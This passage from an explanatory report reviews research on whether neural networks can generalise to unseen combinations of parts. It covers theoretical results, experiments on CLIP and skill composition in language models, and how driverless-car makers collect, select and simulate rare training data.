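The proof covers factors with two values each and a linear classifier, which computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. Gradient descent trains the classifier on a standard loss. The permitted sets can be either all those with just over half of the combinations, or those containing one starting combination and k others that each differ from it in a single factor. Under these conditions, the representations must be linearly factored, and the shift for one factor must be *orthogonal*, or at right angles, to the shift for any other.

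The argument relies on the known result that gradient descent on this kind of loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If every permitted training set has to produce the same probabilities, all the combinations must lie exactly on the edge of that margin. Changing an object's shape then cannot alter its score for colour. It follows that changing the colour always produces the same shift, at right angles to the shift for shape.

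Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that representations of this kind are sufficient under the same conditions. More generally, they found that a linear classifier needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has. They note that 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen combinations, again 12,988 in the rendering example, can be enough to generalize to the whole grid.

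The word "requires" in the title depends on assuming stability, which is a very demanding condition. A network that labelled every image correctly, but with slightly different confidence after retraining, would violate it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation, and the large vision models they measured only partly match the predicted geometry. The theorem is best read as describing perfect and perfectly repeatable generalisation, which a useful network may not need.

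Their framework also records which things are in a picture but not how they relate. One of their illustrations contrasts a cat on a person with a person on a cat. A representation that only adds a vector for "cat" to a vector for "person" would be the same for both pictures.

### Parts made of parts

Unlike a sum, a face has several levels, since it consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data a network needs to learn such hierarchies. It introduces a family of artificial tasks, the *random hierarchy model*, in which a program generates each input from its label. The program replaces the label with one of m possible groups of s high-level features, then replaces each of those features with one of m possible groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The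 network receives only the lowest-level features and has to recover the label.

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the input, sᴸ. But deep networks learned the task from about

P = C × mᴸ

examples, where C is the number of labels. In one setting with eight labels, eight alternatives, groups of two and three levels, there are 8⁸ or about 17 million possible inputs, and the formula gives 4,096 examples. With five levels, the number of inputs would rise to about 8 × 10²⁸, but the number of examples only to 262,144. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, so for them the combinatorial explosion was real.

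Deep networks succeeded by discovering synonyms, which are groups of low-level features that are alternative versions of the same higher-level feature. Two synonyms occur equally often with any given label, so a learner can use the matching frequencies to treat them as one, then repeat the process a level higher. To do this it must distinguish real differences in frequency from chance. If each level has v different features, the real differences have a relative size of about √(mv/mᴸ), and the chance fluctuations in P examples about √(Cmv/P). The two are equal when P = C × mᴸ. Cagnetta and colleagues looked inside their trained networks and found that insensitivity to swapping synonyms appeared at this same amount of data.

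The result doesn't rely on smoothness or low-dimensional surfaces, the assumptions usually used to overcome the curse of dimensionality. In some versions of the task, every possible sequence of features occurs, and changing one feature can change the label. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) extended the result in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proving that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such tasks from roughly mᴸ examples if its designers know the size of the groups and build it to match. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the amount of data needed to predict the last word of an artificial text with this kind of structure also grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

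Cagnetta and colleagues tried the formula on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With three levels and 5 to 15 alternatives, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they chose reasonable values for the number of levels and alternatives rather than measuring them in the photographs.

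The artificial tasks are also simpler than the real world in two ways that matter for safety. First, all the alternatives are equally probable, so the basic model contains no rare inputs, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes. Second, each group of low-level features can belong to only one higher-level feature, so meaning never changes with context.

### Structure that a learner cannot find

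Cagnetta and colleagues then altered the rules so that every group of features occurred equally often with every label. The hierarchy remained, but no group of features helped predict the label on its own. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A simple task of this kind is to determine whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of ones, where seeing all but one of the digits doesn't help predict the answer.

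Danhofer and colleagues, including Poggio, proved that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, but here too a function can have structure without being learnable. In outline, they translate the program into a circuit of simple gates, each with only a few inputs, and show that the number of gates grows polynomially. Deep networks can exploit this sparsity to use fewer parameters. To approximate a sparse function of d inputs with an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose structure matches the function's needs about d × (1/ε)². For 13 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10 trillion parameters compared with 1,300, ignoring constant factors.

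The theorem covers too many functions to explain why learning works. A good encryption program runs quickly, so it is compositionally sparse, yet its designers intend its output to look random to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by the cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which implies that if secure encryption of a standard kind is possible, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. The bottleneck here is computation. Since the number of small circuits is limited, the PAC bound implies that a moderate number of examples would determine a nearly correct one, but no feasible search would find it.

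Learning is much easier when the learner also receives the intermediate results, because it can then study each small step separately. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and that ordinary text is good training material because it often contains the steps between a question and its answer. They say it is still an open problem how much of this help a learner needs and whether gradient descent can find the right steps on its own.

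Real tasks may not have useful steps. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) offers as a counterexample the path of a mass under the gravity of many others, which does not split into a few functions with a few inputs each. Strictly, the theorem still holds, because the definition allows many functions as long as each is small, and a computer can simulate the path over a limited time by adding up the pull of one body after another in many small time steps. But a task can meet the definition and still have steps that are hard to learn. A learner that saw only the starting and final positions would have to discover thousands of hidden steps.

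Poggio and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they could not rigorously explain why practical problems should have a compositional structure. They conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure, by leading people to describe images in terms of parts and to choose problems that can be described the same way.

### Building the structure in

Yuille and Liu proposed compositional models designed to learn parts and the rules for combining them, the grammar, from a finite dataset and then apply both to unseen combinations. The models would interpret an image by *analysis by synthesis*, searching for the arrangement of parts that best reproduced it.

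They also wanted models of cause and effect in the three-dimensional world. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets accurately, they note, but needed a lot of data to set the details of its many circles. Newton's laws have very few adjustable numbers and apply to situations no one has observed. Similarly, a program that modeled how light, surfaces and viewpoint produce an image would not need images of every sofa from every angle.

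Yuille and Liu's main evidence comes from CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from robots. CAPTCHAs are a small example of a combinatorial problem, because the letters can vary in font, overlap and hide one another in an enormous number of ways. In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues published a model that built letters from elementary pieces and treated shape separately from surface appearance. Its part detectors found candidate letters, and a second stage checked whether the candidates made sense together. If one letter covered part of another, the model could treat the missing piece as hidden rather than reject the letter. Yuille and Liu report that deep networks did much worse on such images.

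This is fair evidence that the right built-in structure can replace a lot of data. But an alphabet is an unusually favourable case, because the designers know in advance what the objects are and that they are made of strokes. Yuille and Liu acknowledged that learning the parts and the grammar is hard, and that experts disagree even on what kind of grammar to use. They also acknowledged that there were few good generative models for anything other than faces, letters and regular textures.

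Explicit models of this kind have not replaced deep networks. Much of the later research, including both papers by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, looks for compositional structure that emerges inside ordinary networks. Even Alan Yuille now expects progress from both approaches.

### The argument from human vision

Yuille and Liu also think compositional learning is possible because people seem to do it. Adults learn new objects from a handful of examples and ignore misleading surroundings, although the billion or so images they see each year cover almost none of the possible combinations. Yuille and Liu quote the mathematician Stuart Geman's remark that "the world is compositional or God exists", since otherwise God would have had to wire human intelligence by hand.

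Evolution shaped much of the human visual system, so the images a person sees in a lifetime understate the data behind human vision. But even evolution could not have covered all the combinations. A billion animals seeing a billion images a year for 500 million years would have seen 5 × 10²⁶ images. That is less than a trillionth of the 10³⁹ in the rendering example, even if no two were alike. Evolution could only have passed on general rules and biases, which supports Geman's point.

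A better reply is that the argument does not count against deep networks in particular. Yuille and Liu observe that young children learn slowly at first and then speed up, perhaps because they have acquired enough building blocks to describe new objects in terms of familiar ones. They suggest that a deep network's stored templates could serve as building blocks too, and cite networks that, after training on many categories, learned new ones from a few examples. If so, the difference between people and networks may be a matter of degree.

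Human experience also differs from a photograph collection. Most of the thirty images a person sees each second are near-copies of one another, so the number of distinct scenes is much smaller than a billion. But a person can walk around a sofa or lift a cup and observe what changes, which separates the factors in a way that random photographs do not. Better data, as well as a better learner, might therefore explain human success.

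The argument also applies only to performance on typical scenes. People misjudge distances, overlook cyclists and miss tumours, and no one has tested human vision on more than a tiny share of the possible images. Human vision is therefore relevant to whether a finite dataset can be large enough for training, but it gives no method for showing that a learner is safe on rare inputs.

### When meaning depends on context

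All these results rely on parts that keep their meaning from one combination to the next. Trager and colleagues note that words would be useless if their meanings did not carry over between sentences, but that context always affects those meanings to some extent. In one of their examples, a program tries to represent coloured objects by combining separate vectors for colours and things. This works for "green car", but "green house" also suggests a glass building for plants, which need not be green.

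They show mathematically that, for models such as CLIP, which match images with captions, a caption's representation can be written as a sum of vectors, one for each factor, only if the factors are independent given the image. For any particular picture, the model's probabilities for the object must be the same whichever colour the caption mentions. The real world often breaks this rule, but small violations may be harmless. Replacing the exact representations with the nearest sums leaves the model's top answer unchanged if the most probable value of each factor stays the same whatever the other factors are, but causes errors when context changes which value is right.

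Driving has many such cases. A green light means "go", but not if a police officer in the junction is holding up a hand. A person on the pavement is usually no reason to brake, but a child running after a ball is. In each example, the correct response depends on several factors jointly. If every exception were separate, the number of unknowns would increase from row to row, as in the table above.

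Many exceptions, however, follow rules of their own. "The officer overrides the light" is a simple function of two inputs that holds in any weather and on any street. A network that learned this rule would not need to see officers at every kind of junction, only enough examples to show that the officer matters and the colour of the uniform does not. But a network could not work out from green things and houses that a "green house" is a glass building for growing plants, so it can get the phrase right only if the phrase, or something very like it, is in the data.

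## Experiments on whether networks handle new combinations

Premise 3, that a deep network is reliable only on inputs like those in its training set, began as a generalisation from a few failures. The missed sofas that Yuille and Liu mention come from a 2016 test in which Qiu and Yuille moved a virtual camera around a computer-generated sofa. A standard detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding the object and penalises false alarms, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint, probably because the training photographs favoured certain angles. The monkey with the guitar comes from a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues. The network took the monkey for a human, apparently because monkeys seldom hold guitars, and the guitar for a bird, apparently because the picture showed a jungle, where birds are common. These errors may also have other causes, since the guitar hides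 part of the monkey and any object pasted into a picture looks unnatural.

### Unfamiliar pairings in photographs

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, ran a controlled version of the monkey test on CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Their version of CLIP had learned from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. To measure how familiar a pair of concepts was, they compared how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

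PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. If 1% of captions mention a monkey and 1% mention a guitar, chance alone would put both words in 0.01% of captions. PMI is the logarithm of the actual share divided by this chance share, so it is zero if the two are equal and negative if the actual share is smaller. Without the division, a low score on a pair might only mean that one of the two objects is rare.

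Qu and Xie then pasted a small picture of another object at a random spot in each of a set of ImageNet photographs. Every photograph had something pasted into it, so only the familiarity of the pairing varied systematically. CLIP's accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the least familiar pairings than on the 5% with the most familiar. On 200,000 computer-generated images of paired concepts, the gap was 14 points, a relative drop of 30%. The image generator might have drawn unfamiliar pairs badly, which would exaggerate that gap, but Qu and Xie judged those images realistic, and the pasting test avoids the problem.

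The effect carried over to LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. LLaVA was less accurate on unfamiliar pairings, and it tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often appear together, whatever the right answer was.

Further training on pasted images reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on new pasted images, but made almost no difference on the generated ones. The network had apparently learned to cope with pasted objects rather than unusual pairings in general. The sensitivity to context that Yuille and Liu described is therefore real and hard to remove, although it reduces CLIP's accuracy only somewhat.

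### More images or more combinations

Two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in how many combinations they contain. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* separates the *volume* of data, the number of images, from its *diversity*, the number of different values and combinations they contain. Each experiment has two factors with n values each. Every value appears in training with k values of the other factor, so the training set contains n × k of the n² combinations. The network must then label both factors in images of the remaining combinations. Other features, such as position, vary freely.

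The images came from five collections: coloured handwritten digits, hearts of different sizes and angles, simple rendered objects, rendered animals against different backgrounds, and irregular shapes invented for the study. The main network was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which the researchers trained from scratch. They deliberately favoured the networks, for instance by choosing the version of each one that did best on the test combinations.

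Each factor had three values, and each value was paired with only two values of the other factor, so the networks were trained on six of the nine combinations. They labelled these almost perfectly, but accuracy on the other three dropped by 27 to 95%. In every collection, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor, with drops ranging from 3% for the orientation of irregular shapes to 17% for the hue of rendered objects. Digit recognition fell by about 78%, to below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits, probably because each colour had appeared with only two of the digits and the network had learned to treat colour as evidence against the third.

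Adding images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. The researchers quadrupled the training set, up to 120,000 images in two of the collections, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80% lower. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it gave each value only one partner. If every red object is a square, no number of images can show whether the label "square" refers to the shape or the colour. But more images also failed to help in a second test, which used real photographs of objects and gave each value two partners.

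More diversity did help. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the researchers added values to each factor, and also when they kept the values fixed and added combinations. Their results for a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as today's language models, show the contrast:

| Images | Partners seen per value | Number of images | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
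|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 94.5% |
| Irregular shapes | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 66.0% |
| Irregular shapes | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | 57.3% |

Doubling the share of combinations seen in training removed most of the errors on digits, even though the number of training examples stayed the same. On irregular shapes, results did not improve when the number of examples doubled but the share of combinations stayed the same.

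The researchers also examined the networks' internal representations and found three phases as diversity grew:

- With under about 10% of the combinations, the networks relied on accidental features. Even a new classifier trained on every combination could not reliably read the factors from their representations, and performance on unseen combinations was no better than guessing.
- With roughly 25 to 75%, such a classifier could read both factors perfectly, but the network's own output was right on only 60 to 80% of unseen combinations. The information was present in a form that the network misread when the combination was new.
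- Above about 75%, the representations came close to a plain sum of one vector per value, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% in most collections.

Many combinations of words are rare in web data. The paper includes a grid of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M captions, and most of its cells are empty. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, hardly ever occur. Qu and Xie list 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in the LAION-400M captions. These words can form 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples.

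### Why the share of combinations is a poor guide

The same experiments suggest that networks do not always need to see 75% of all combinations. When the researchers increased the number of values n and kept the number of partners k fixed, accuracy on unseen combinations rose, even though the networks saw a smaller share of the grid. If networks did always need 75%, the training conclusion would be correct, because covering that share is feasible for ten digits in ten colours but not for 10³⁹ renderings of one object.

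*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) found the same pattern with robots that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots always practised a third of the possible commands. They succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns (180 possible commands), but on 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns (48 possible commands). With the larger vocabulary, they practised each word in many more combinations.

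One explanation is that memorising becomes a worse strategy as the grid grows. A network can easily store 16 separate commands, so it is less likely to learn what each word contributes. With 60 commands, learning the words is simpler than storing every command. If this is right, the number of different contexts in which a part appears matters more than the share of combinations in the dataset, and the number of contexts does not have to grow exponentially as factors are added.

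### Models trained on web images

Large general-purpose vision models learn from far more varied images than these small networks do. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tested them by training a small classifier on their representations, leaving the models themselves unchanged. They all beat the ResNet-50 trained from scratch but still needed diverse combinations. On irregular shapes, a classifier using a large DINO model, which learns from images without captions, got 70% of unseen combinations right after training on 25% of the grid and 95% right after training on 93% of it. With CLIP, accuracy rose from 64% to 84%.

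CLIP was better with colours, while DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family, was better with shape, size and orientation. The captions used to train CLIP often mention colours but rarely exact angles, which may explain part of the difference.

Uselis and colleagues extended these measurements in 2026 to many versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. They measured how much of the variation in each model's representations a sum of vectors could explain, where a score of 1 means all of it. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. The directions for different factors were also nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (a right angle is 0), compared with 0.32 for the random network.

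They then trained simple classifiers on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on other combinations. Models with a higher score for additive structure were consistently more accurate. The relationship held when the share of training combinations varied from 0.1% to 99.9%. This is a correlation, and some other quality of the better models might cause both the additive structure and the accuracy. Still, it supports the theory that additive representations are what allow a network to handle new combinations.

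### When a larger network helps

Redhardt and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. On their artificial tasks, larger networks did better on new combinations, even though they could instead have used the extra capacity to memorise the training tasks. Each task was itself a small network, made by adding together a few weight matrices from a fixed set. The result also held in a simple grid world, where the tasks combined different rewards for an agent to pursue.

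*COGITAO* (2025) used visual reasoning puzzles to test whether larger networks handle new combinations better. It trained networks with 1, 5 and 25 million weights on 100,000 examples, and the larger ones did no better. Qu and Xie also found little benefit from size. Among the four CLIP models they compared, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pairings was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

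Differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks help "given sufficient data", and they drew fresh examples throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. In the other two experiments, the networks grew but the training data stayed the same. A larger network can represent a general rule more accurately, but it cannot recover a distinction that the training data don't determine. The puzzles may also have needed networks with more than 25 million weights, since some networks in the artificial tasks were larger than that.

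Redhardt and colleagues also varied how often each part appeared in the training tasks. Performance on new combinations was no worse when a few parts appeared more often than the others, but it dropped noticeably when a few parts were rare. Text-to-image generators, given requests such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt, succeeded more often on the types of request where a simple classifier could identify the individual ingredients from the generator's internal activity.

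### Rare parts and rare combinations

Networks can need very many examples to learn a single part. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including CLIP models and image generators. Performance rose in a straight line as the number of examples grew exponentially. For instance, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds five points of accuracy, adding another five takes 10,000 examples in total, and five more takes 100,000.

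The pattern survived when the 50 million training images most similar to the test images were removed, so near-copies in the training set do not explain it. This is a problem for rare concepts, which make up most of the concepts in web collections. But this exponential growth differs from the combinatorial explosion because it describes the data needed to learn one concept more accurately. The total data needed would be out of reach only if every combination required as much data as a single concept.

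In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, tested CLIP on new combinations of objects. They searched two standard sets of captioned photographs for combinations of objects that each occurred in a model's training data, but never together. Given a caption, CLIP had to place the right photograph among its first ten choices. It did about as well on the new combinations as on the familiar ones. When it had to find the caption for a photograph, it did only slightly worse on the new combinations.

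The frequencies of the individual objects predicted the model's success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined them in a geometric mean, which multiplies the frequencies together and takes the root, so one very rare object lowers the whole score. A model that has learned "dog" well but "anvil" poorly will have trouble with a dog on an anvil. Rare parts also hurt performance in the artificial tasks. This means that a dataset needs enough examples of each object, not of each combination.

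Qu and Xie found that unfamiliar pairings do reduce accuracy even when both objects are common. The two studies used the same kind of model, and three differences in method explain much of the disagreement:

- *What counted as new.* Wiedemer and colleagues counted a photograph of five objects as new if all five had never appeared together, even if the model had seen every pair of them. Qu and Xie looked at pairs, including some that never occurred in training.
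- *Which combinations they tested.* Everyday photographs contain plausible combinations, such as a kitchen with an unusual set of utensils. Qu and Xie deliberately included pairings that hardly ever occur.
- *How exact the answer had to be.* A model can often get the right photograph into its top ten by recognising one or two objects. To classify an ImageNet picture, it has to choose one category out of 1,000.

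CLIP therefore seems able to handle new combinations of common objects in ordinary scenes, but how well it recognises each object still depends partly on which other objects usually appear with it. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only whether CLIP could identify which objects were present. They expect its performance to be less predictable on harder tasks, such as matching colours to the right objects.

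### Language tests with more parts at once

Language makes it easier to control how many parts a task combines. In *-CFQ* (2020), Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues used artificial questions about films that a network had to translate into database queries. A program generated every question from known grammar rules, so the researchers could keep the frequency of each rule similar in training and testing while changing how the rules combined. In earlier work with about 100,000 training examples, accuracy was over 98% when combinations had the same frequencies in training and testing, but under 20% when the frequencies were very different.

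Tsarkov and colleagues increased the training set to nearly 900,000 examples. The network still made about ten times as many errors when the test combinations differed even moderately from the training combinations as when they did not differ. However, errors on the differing combinations were still decreasing at the largest training size, whereas errors on familiar combinations had begun to level off at 100,000 to 300,000 examples. The researchers kept the network's size and training time fixed, so they did not test what a larger network could do with the extra data.

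They also expanded the grammar, once with nearly 190 rules that mostly introduced new vocabulary and once with 15 rules for new sentence structures. The vocabulary rules caused fewer extra errors, even though they made far more questions possible. The size of the input space was therefore a poor predictor of difficulty. The network was better at putting new words into familiar structures than at combining structures in new ways.

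*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on combinations of more and more skills. The model must write a few sentences on a given topic that illustrate k language skills at once, such as metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical argument. With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are nearly eight billion possible requests for five skills. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did reasonably well with five skills, while three were too many for most other models. From the frequencies of skills and topics in web text, Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used combinations absent from its training data. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is a lower limit on what language models can do.

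Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, then tried to teach smaller models to combine skills. They trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights, on short texts that GPT-4 had written. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The test used other categories, such as logic and common sense, and counted an answer as a success only if it earned full marks:

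| Skills in the training texts | 1 skill tested | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One at a time | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on texts that each used a single skill did little to help the model use three together. Those texts covered every skill in the test, so only the combinations were new. Training the model to combine some skills helped it combine others, including in larger groups than it had trained on. The scores were similar when Claude 3 Opus, a different company's model, replaced GPT-4 as the grader.

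The success rate also falls from left to right, as the number of skills increases. If the fully trained model applied each skill independently with 96% success, it would combine five skills 82% of the time, but it did so 2% of the time. Part of the decline comes from the rules of the test, which limit an answer to one sentence fewer than the number of skills. The rest suggests that the skills interfere with one another, so a model that handles new pairs well may still fail on new groups of five.

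Diversity again mattered more than volume. Zhao and colleagues compared training on about 10,000 texts containing one or two skills with training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which contained three. The model trained on the smaller set did better with every number of skills from two to five. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models. Their performance rose sharply when training moved from single skills to pairs, and was best when the training data mixed examples containing one to six skills.

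### Separate skills, missing skills and robots

Two experiments from 2026 tested what language models can recombine. In *Skill Neologisms*, researchers taught a model with three billion weights two forms of logical argument that it had been bad at. They used about 300 examples for each form, combining it with other skills but never with the other form. The model could then use both accurately in one text. This is a clear, though small, example of a model combining separately learned skills in a new way.

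*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested models on tasks that included a step they had not practised. The models first practised basic operations on one-dimensional data, with rewards for correct answers. This practice transferred only weakly to a harder task with points in several dimensions, which also required the model to split a set of points along a chosen dimension. It also brought only modest gains on familiar problems presented through realistic descriptions, where the model first had to recognise what kind of problem it faced, as is nearly always necessary in the real world.

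Robots are still worse than these language models at combining skills in new ways. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. After standard training on demonstrations, they often did well on the combinations of skills in those demonstrations but much worse on other combinations. The gap remained whether the training changed all of the underlying model's weights, a small set of additional ones, or none of them. This may be because the robot can infer the demonstrated action from the camera images, so it never learns to depend on the instruction. It then repeats the usual action when the scene is familiar but the task is new.

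Running separately learned skills one after another improved results on tasks that involved picking and placing, but helped much less when the tasks also involved pressing. A new training method gave the best results on combinations that had not been demonstrated, with every model and every set of tasks, so the models could learn more from the same demonstrations than they did with standard training.

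### What is left of premise 3

If an input is "like" the training data only when the same combination occurs there, the experiments refute premise 3. CLIP can find photographs of objects that never appeared together in its training data, and language models can write texts that combine skills in new ways. But a more limited version of the premise still holds, in that a network is usually much less reliable on a new combination if one of the parts was rare in training, if a part always appeared with the same other parts, or if the input combines more parts than is typical in the training data.

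This changes what a dataset has to contain. A network trained only on driving data with almost no babies can be expected, on this evidence, to perform poorly on babies in any setting. If it has also trained on millions of family photographs, it has learned to recognize babies, and only the combination of a baby and a road is unfamiliar. The results for CLIP suggest that an unfamiliar combination would make a mistake more likely, but not certain.

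The remaining concern is still serious for safety-critical uses. The vision transformer got more than 5% of the unseen coloured digits wrong, even with 80% of the combinations in training and only two factors to label. Accidents often involve several unusual conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist carrying a ladder. The *Skill-Mix* results suggest that success with pairs is weak evidence of success with larger combinations.

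It is also hard to check whether a real dataset is diverse enough. In the controlled experiments, the researchers knew every factor and could count the empty cells in the grid. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in real data are mostly unknown, so it is still unclear which training sets would let a network handle new combinations.

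## Collecting, selecting and simulating training data

Engineers cannot collect every possible input (premise 2), but they may be able to collect the inputs a network needs. The experiments on new combinations suggest that a network needs many examples of each part combined with a variety of other parts, which takes far less data than covering every combination. Makers of driverless cars have tried to get this data by driving more miles, selecting the useful moments from those miles, and simulating events that their cars have rarely or never encountered.

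### More miles

In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that a car would need about 10 billion miles of training data before it could drive safely without supervision, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, Musk was replying to Paul Beisel, a veteran of Apple and the carmaker Rivian, who had called it naive to think that rivals could catch up with Tesla mainly through simulation.

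Tesla's customers had by then driven about 7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that the total passed 10 billion around May, by which time the cars were adding about 29 million miles a day. Customers still had to supervise the system. In October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, promised them unsupervised driving "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

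Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's robotaxi service had reached that total by early September. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving.

None of this refutes Musk, who said that 10 billion miles were necessary but did not promise that they would be sufficient. But it gives no sign of a threshold at that distance. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers without a driver in several cities after about 200 million autonomous miles, 2% of Musk's figure. The two mileages are not directly comparable, because the amount of road data a car needs depends on the rest of the system. Waymo's cars also have lidar (a laser scanner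 that measures distance), radar and detailed maps, and the company relies heavily on simulation.

A long tail also makes each extra mile less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event and that each occurs on average once in 10 billion miles. Together they occur once every million miles. A log of 10 billion miles would miss about 37% of the kinds, and a car would still meet an event of a missing kind every 2.7 million miles on average. A fleet the size of Tesla's would meet about eleven such events a day. Another 10 billion miles, nearly a year of driving for that fleet, would only lengthen the interval to 7.4 million miles. *World Engine* (2026), a study of training on rare events, found similar diminishing returns on a public collection of driving logs, where adding more ordinary data improved performance in dangerous scenes by less and less.

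### Picking out the useful moments

A network learns little from most miles of driving, because nothing unusual happens in them. Engineers can therefore program a fleet's cars to upload a clip only when something suggests trouble, such as a driver taking over, a sudden stop, or a large difference between the network's planned path and the driver's. An event that occurs once in a million miles would happen about 10,000 times a year in a fleet driving 29 million miles a day. At ten seconds a clip, that is less than 30 hours of video. The dataset would hold thousands of examples of one rare and important kind of scene, though still only a tiny fraction of all possible scenes.

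Engineers also search the logs they already have. To find rare driving scenarios for the public dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo combined hand-written rules with language models that can interpret images. The scenarios include construction zones, cars cutting in, and objects such as animals or furniture on the road. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, began with about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 more, favouring those that differed from the existing training data or resembled scenes where the first version of the network had failed.

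Using the current network to decide which examples to add is called *active learning*, and the obvious way of doing it can backfire. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a driving network on 1,000 ten-second clips, then compared ways of choosing more from a pool of 31,539. Their score combines nine measures, including avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

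| Method of choosing 4,000 extra clips | Driving score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| No extra clips | 72.0 |
| Clips on which the network was least certain | 73.46 |
| Random choice | 80.38 |
| Clips that differed most from one another | 83.63 |
| MOSAIC, the researchers' own method | 84.25 |

Choosing the clips the network was least certain about worked much worse than choosing at random, possibly because a network can be uncertain when several paths are equally good, which is not a fault that more data would correct. MOSAIC sorts the clips by city, runs small trials to estimate how quickly clips from each city improve the score, and then adds clips one at a time from whichever city has the largest estimated gain. It took clips first from Boston and Singapore, then from Pittsburgh, and from Las Vegas only near the end. It matched the score of random choice with less than a fifth as many clips.

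In a second experiment, adding the clips on which the network drove worst did about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips, then fell behind. Choosing clips by failure seems to work well at first, but a training set also needs balance. The scores measure typical driving on a fixed set of test scenes, so they don't show how much selection helps with the rarest dangers.

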